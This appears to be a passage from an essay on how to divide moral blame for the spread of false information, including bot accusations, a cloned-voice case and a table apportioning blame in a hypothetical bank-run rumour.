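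Campaigners who call their opponents bots do not have to answer them. The accusation is easy to make, and an ordinary person with an anonymous account can hardly disprove it. But campaigners may also fool themselves. A council that dismissed objections to a data centre as Chinese propaganda would be surprised if three hundred local people came to the meeting.

None of this shows that a particular claim is false, since someone with an interest in blaming bots may have found real ones, as X apparently did. Their interest is still a reason to ask for the evidence.

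### What a fair division would consider

A fair division of moral blame would start with the two usual conditions, how much each party knew and how much control it had. Intent also makes a large difference, since spreading a lie to start a panic is much worse than repeating one carelessly.

What somebody ought to have known depends partly on how hard it was to check. The journalists who broadcast the false tariff story could have phoned the White House, whereas Malone checked the Pikesville recording and the cloned voice passed. The size of the audience also matters, because two minutes of checking is a lot to ask of someone messaging one friend but not of someone broadcasting to two million people.

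Benefit is the most disputable of the five. Making money from a risk isn't wrong in itself, and an unpaid troll may deserve more blame than a paid one. But someone who profits from spreading claims quickly can fairly be expected to pay for checking them, so benefit raises the standard of care. Looking at who benefits also helps identify people who weren't directly involved but may have chosen the conditions under which everyone else worked.

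In the bank story, these considerations separate people whom the but-for test treats alike.

| Party | Knowledge | Control | Intent | Cost of checking | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing company | Should have known that a model can invent stories | Could have held the story back | Not to deceive | Minutes of reading | Cheap articles |
| Bots' operator | Knew that some reposts would be false | Chose what the bots reposted | To earn money, true or not | High per story, but he could have excluded banks | Payment for clicks |
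| Moderator | Very little | A few seconds per alert | None | More time than he had | His wages |
| Social network | Knew how many alerts each moderator received | Could have hired more moderators | Not to harm | Higher staff costs | Advertising income |
| Presenter | Knew that she didn't know | Complete | Perhaps to get attention | One phone call | Attention |
| Savers | Only the rumour and the queue | Could have stayed away, at some risk | To protect their money | Hardly possible | Safe savings |

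The operator deserves the most blame, because he alone knew he would be spreading falsehoods and carried on for the money. The company and the presenter were careless, and the presenter had less excuse, since her question "Is this true?" shows she had thought of checking. The moderator deserves little blame and the savers none. The social network is easy to overlook because it did nothing unusual that night, but months earlier it had decided how many seconds the moderator would have for each alert.
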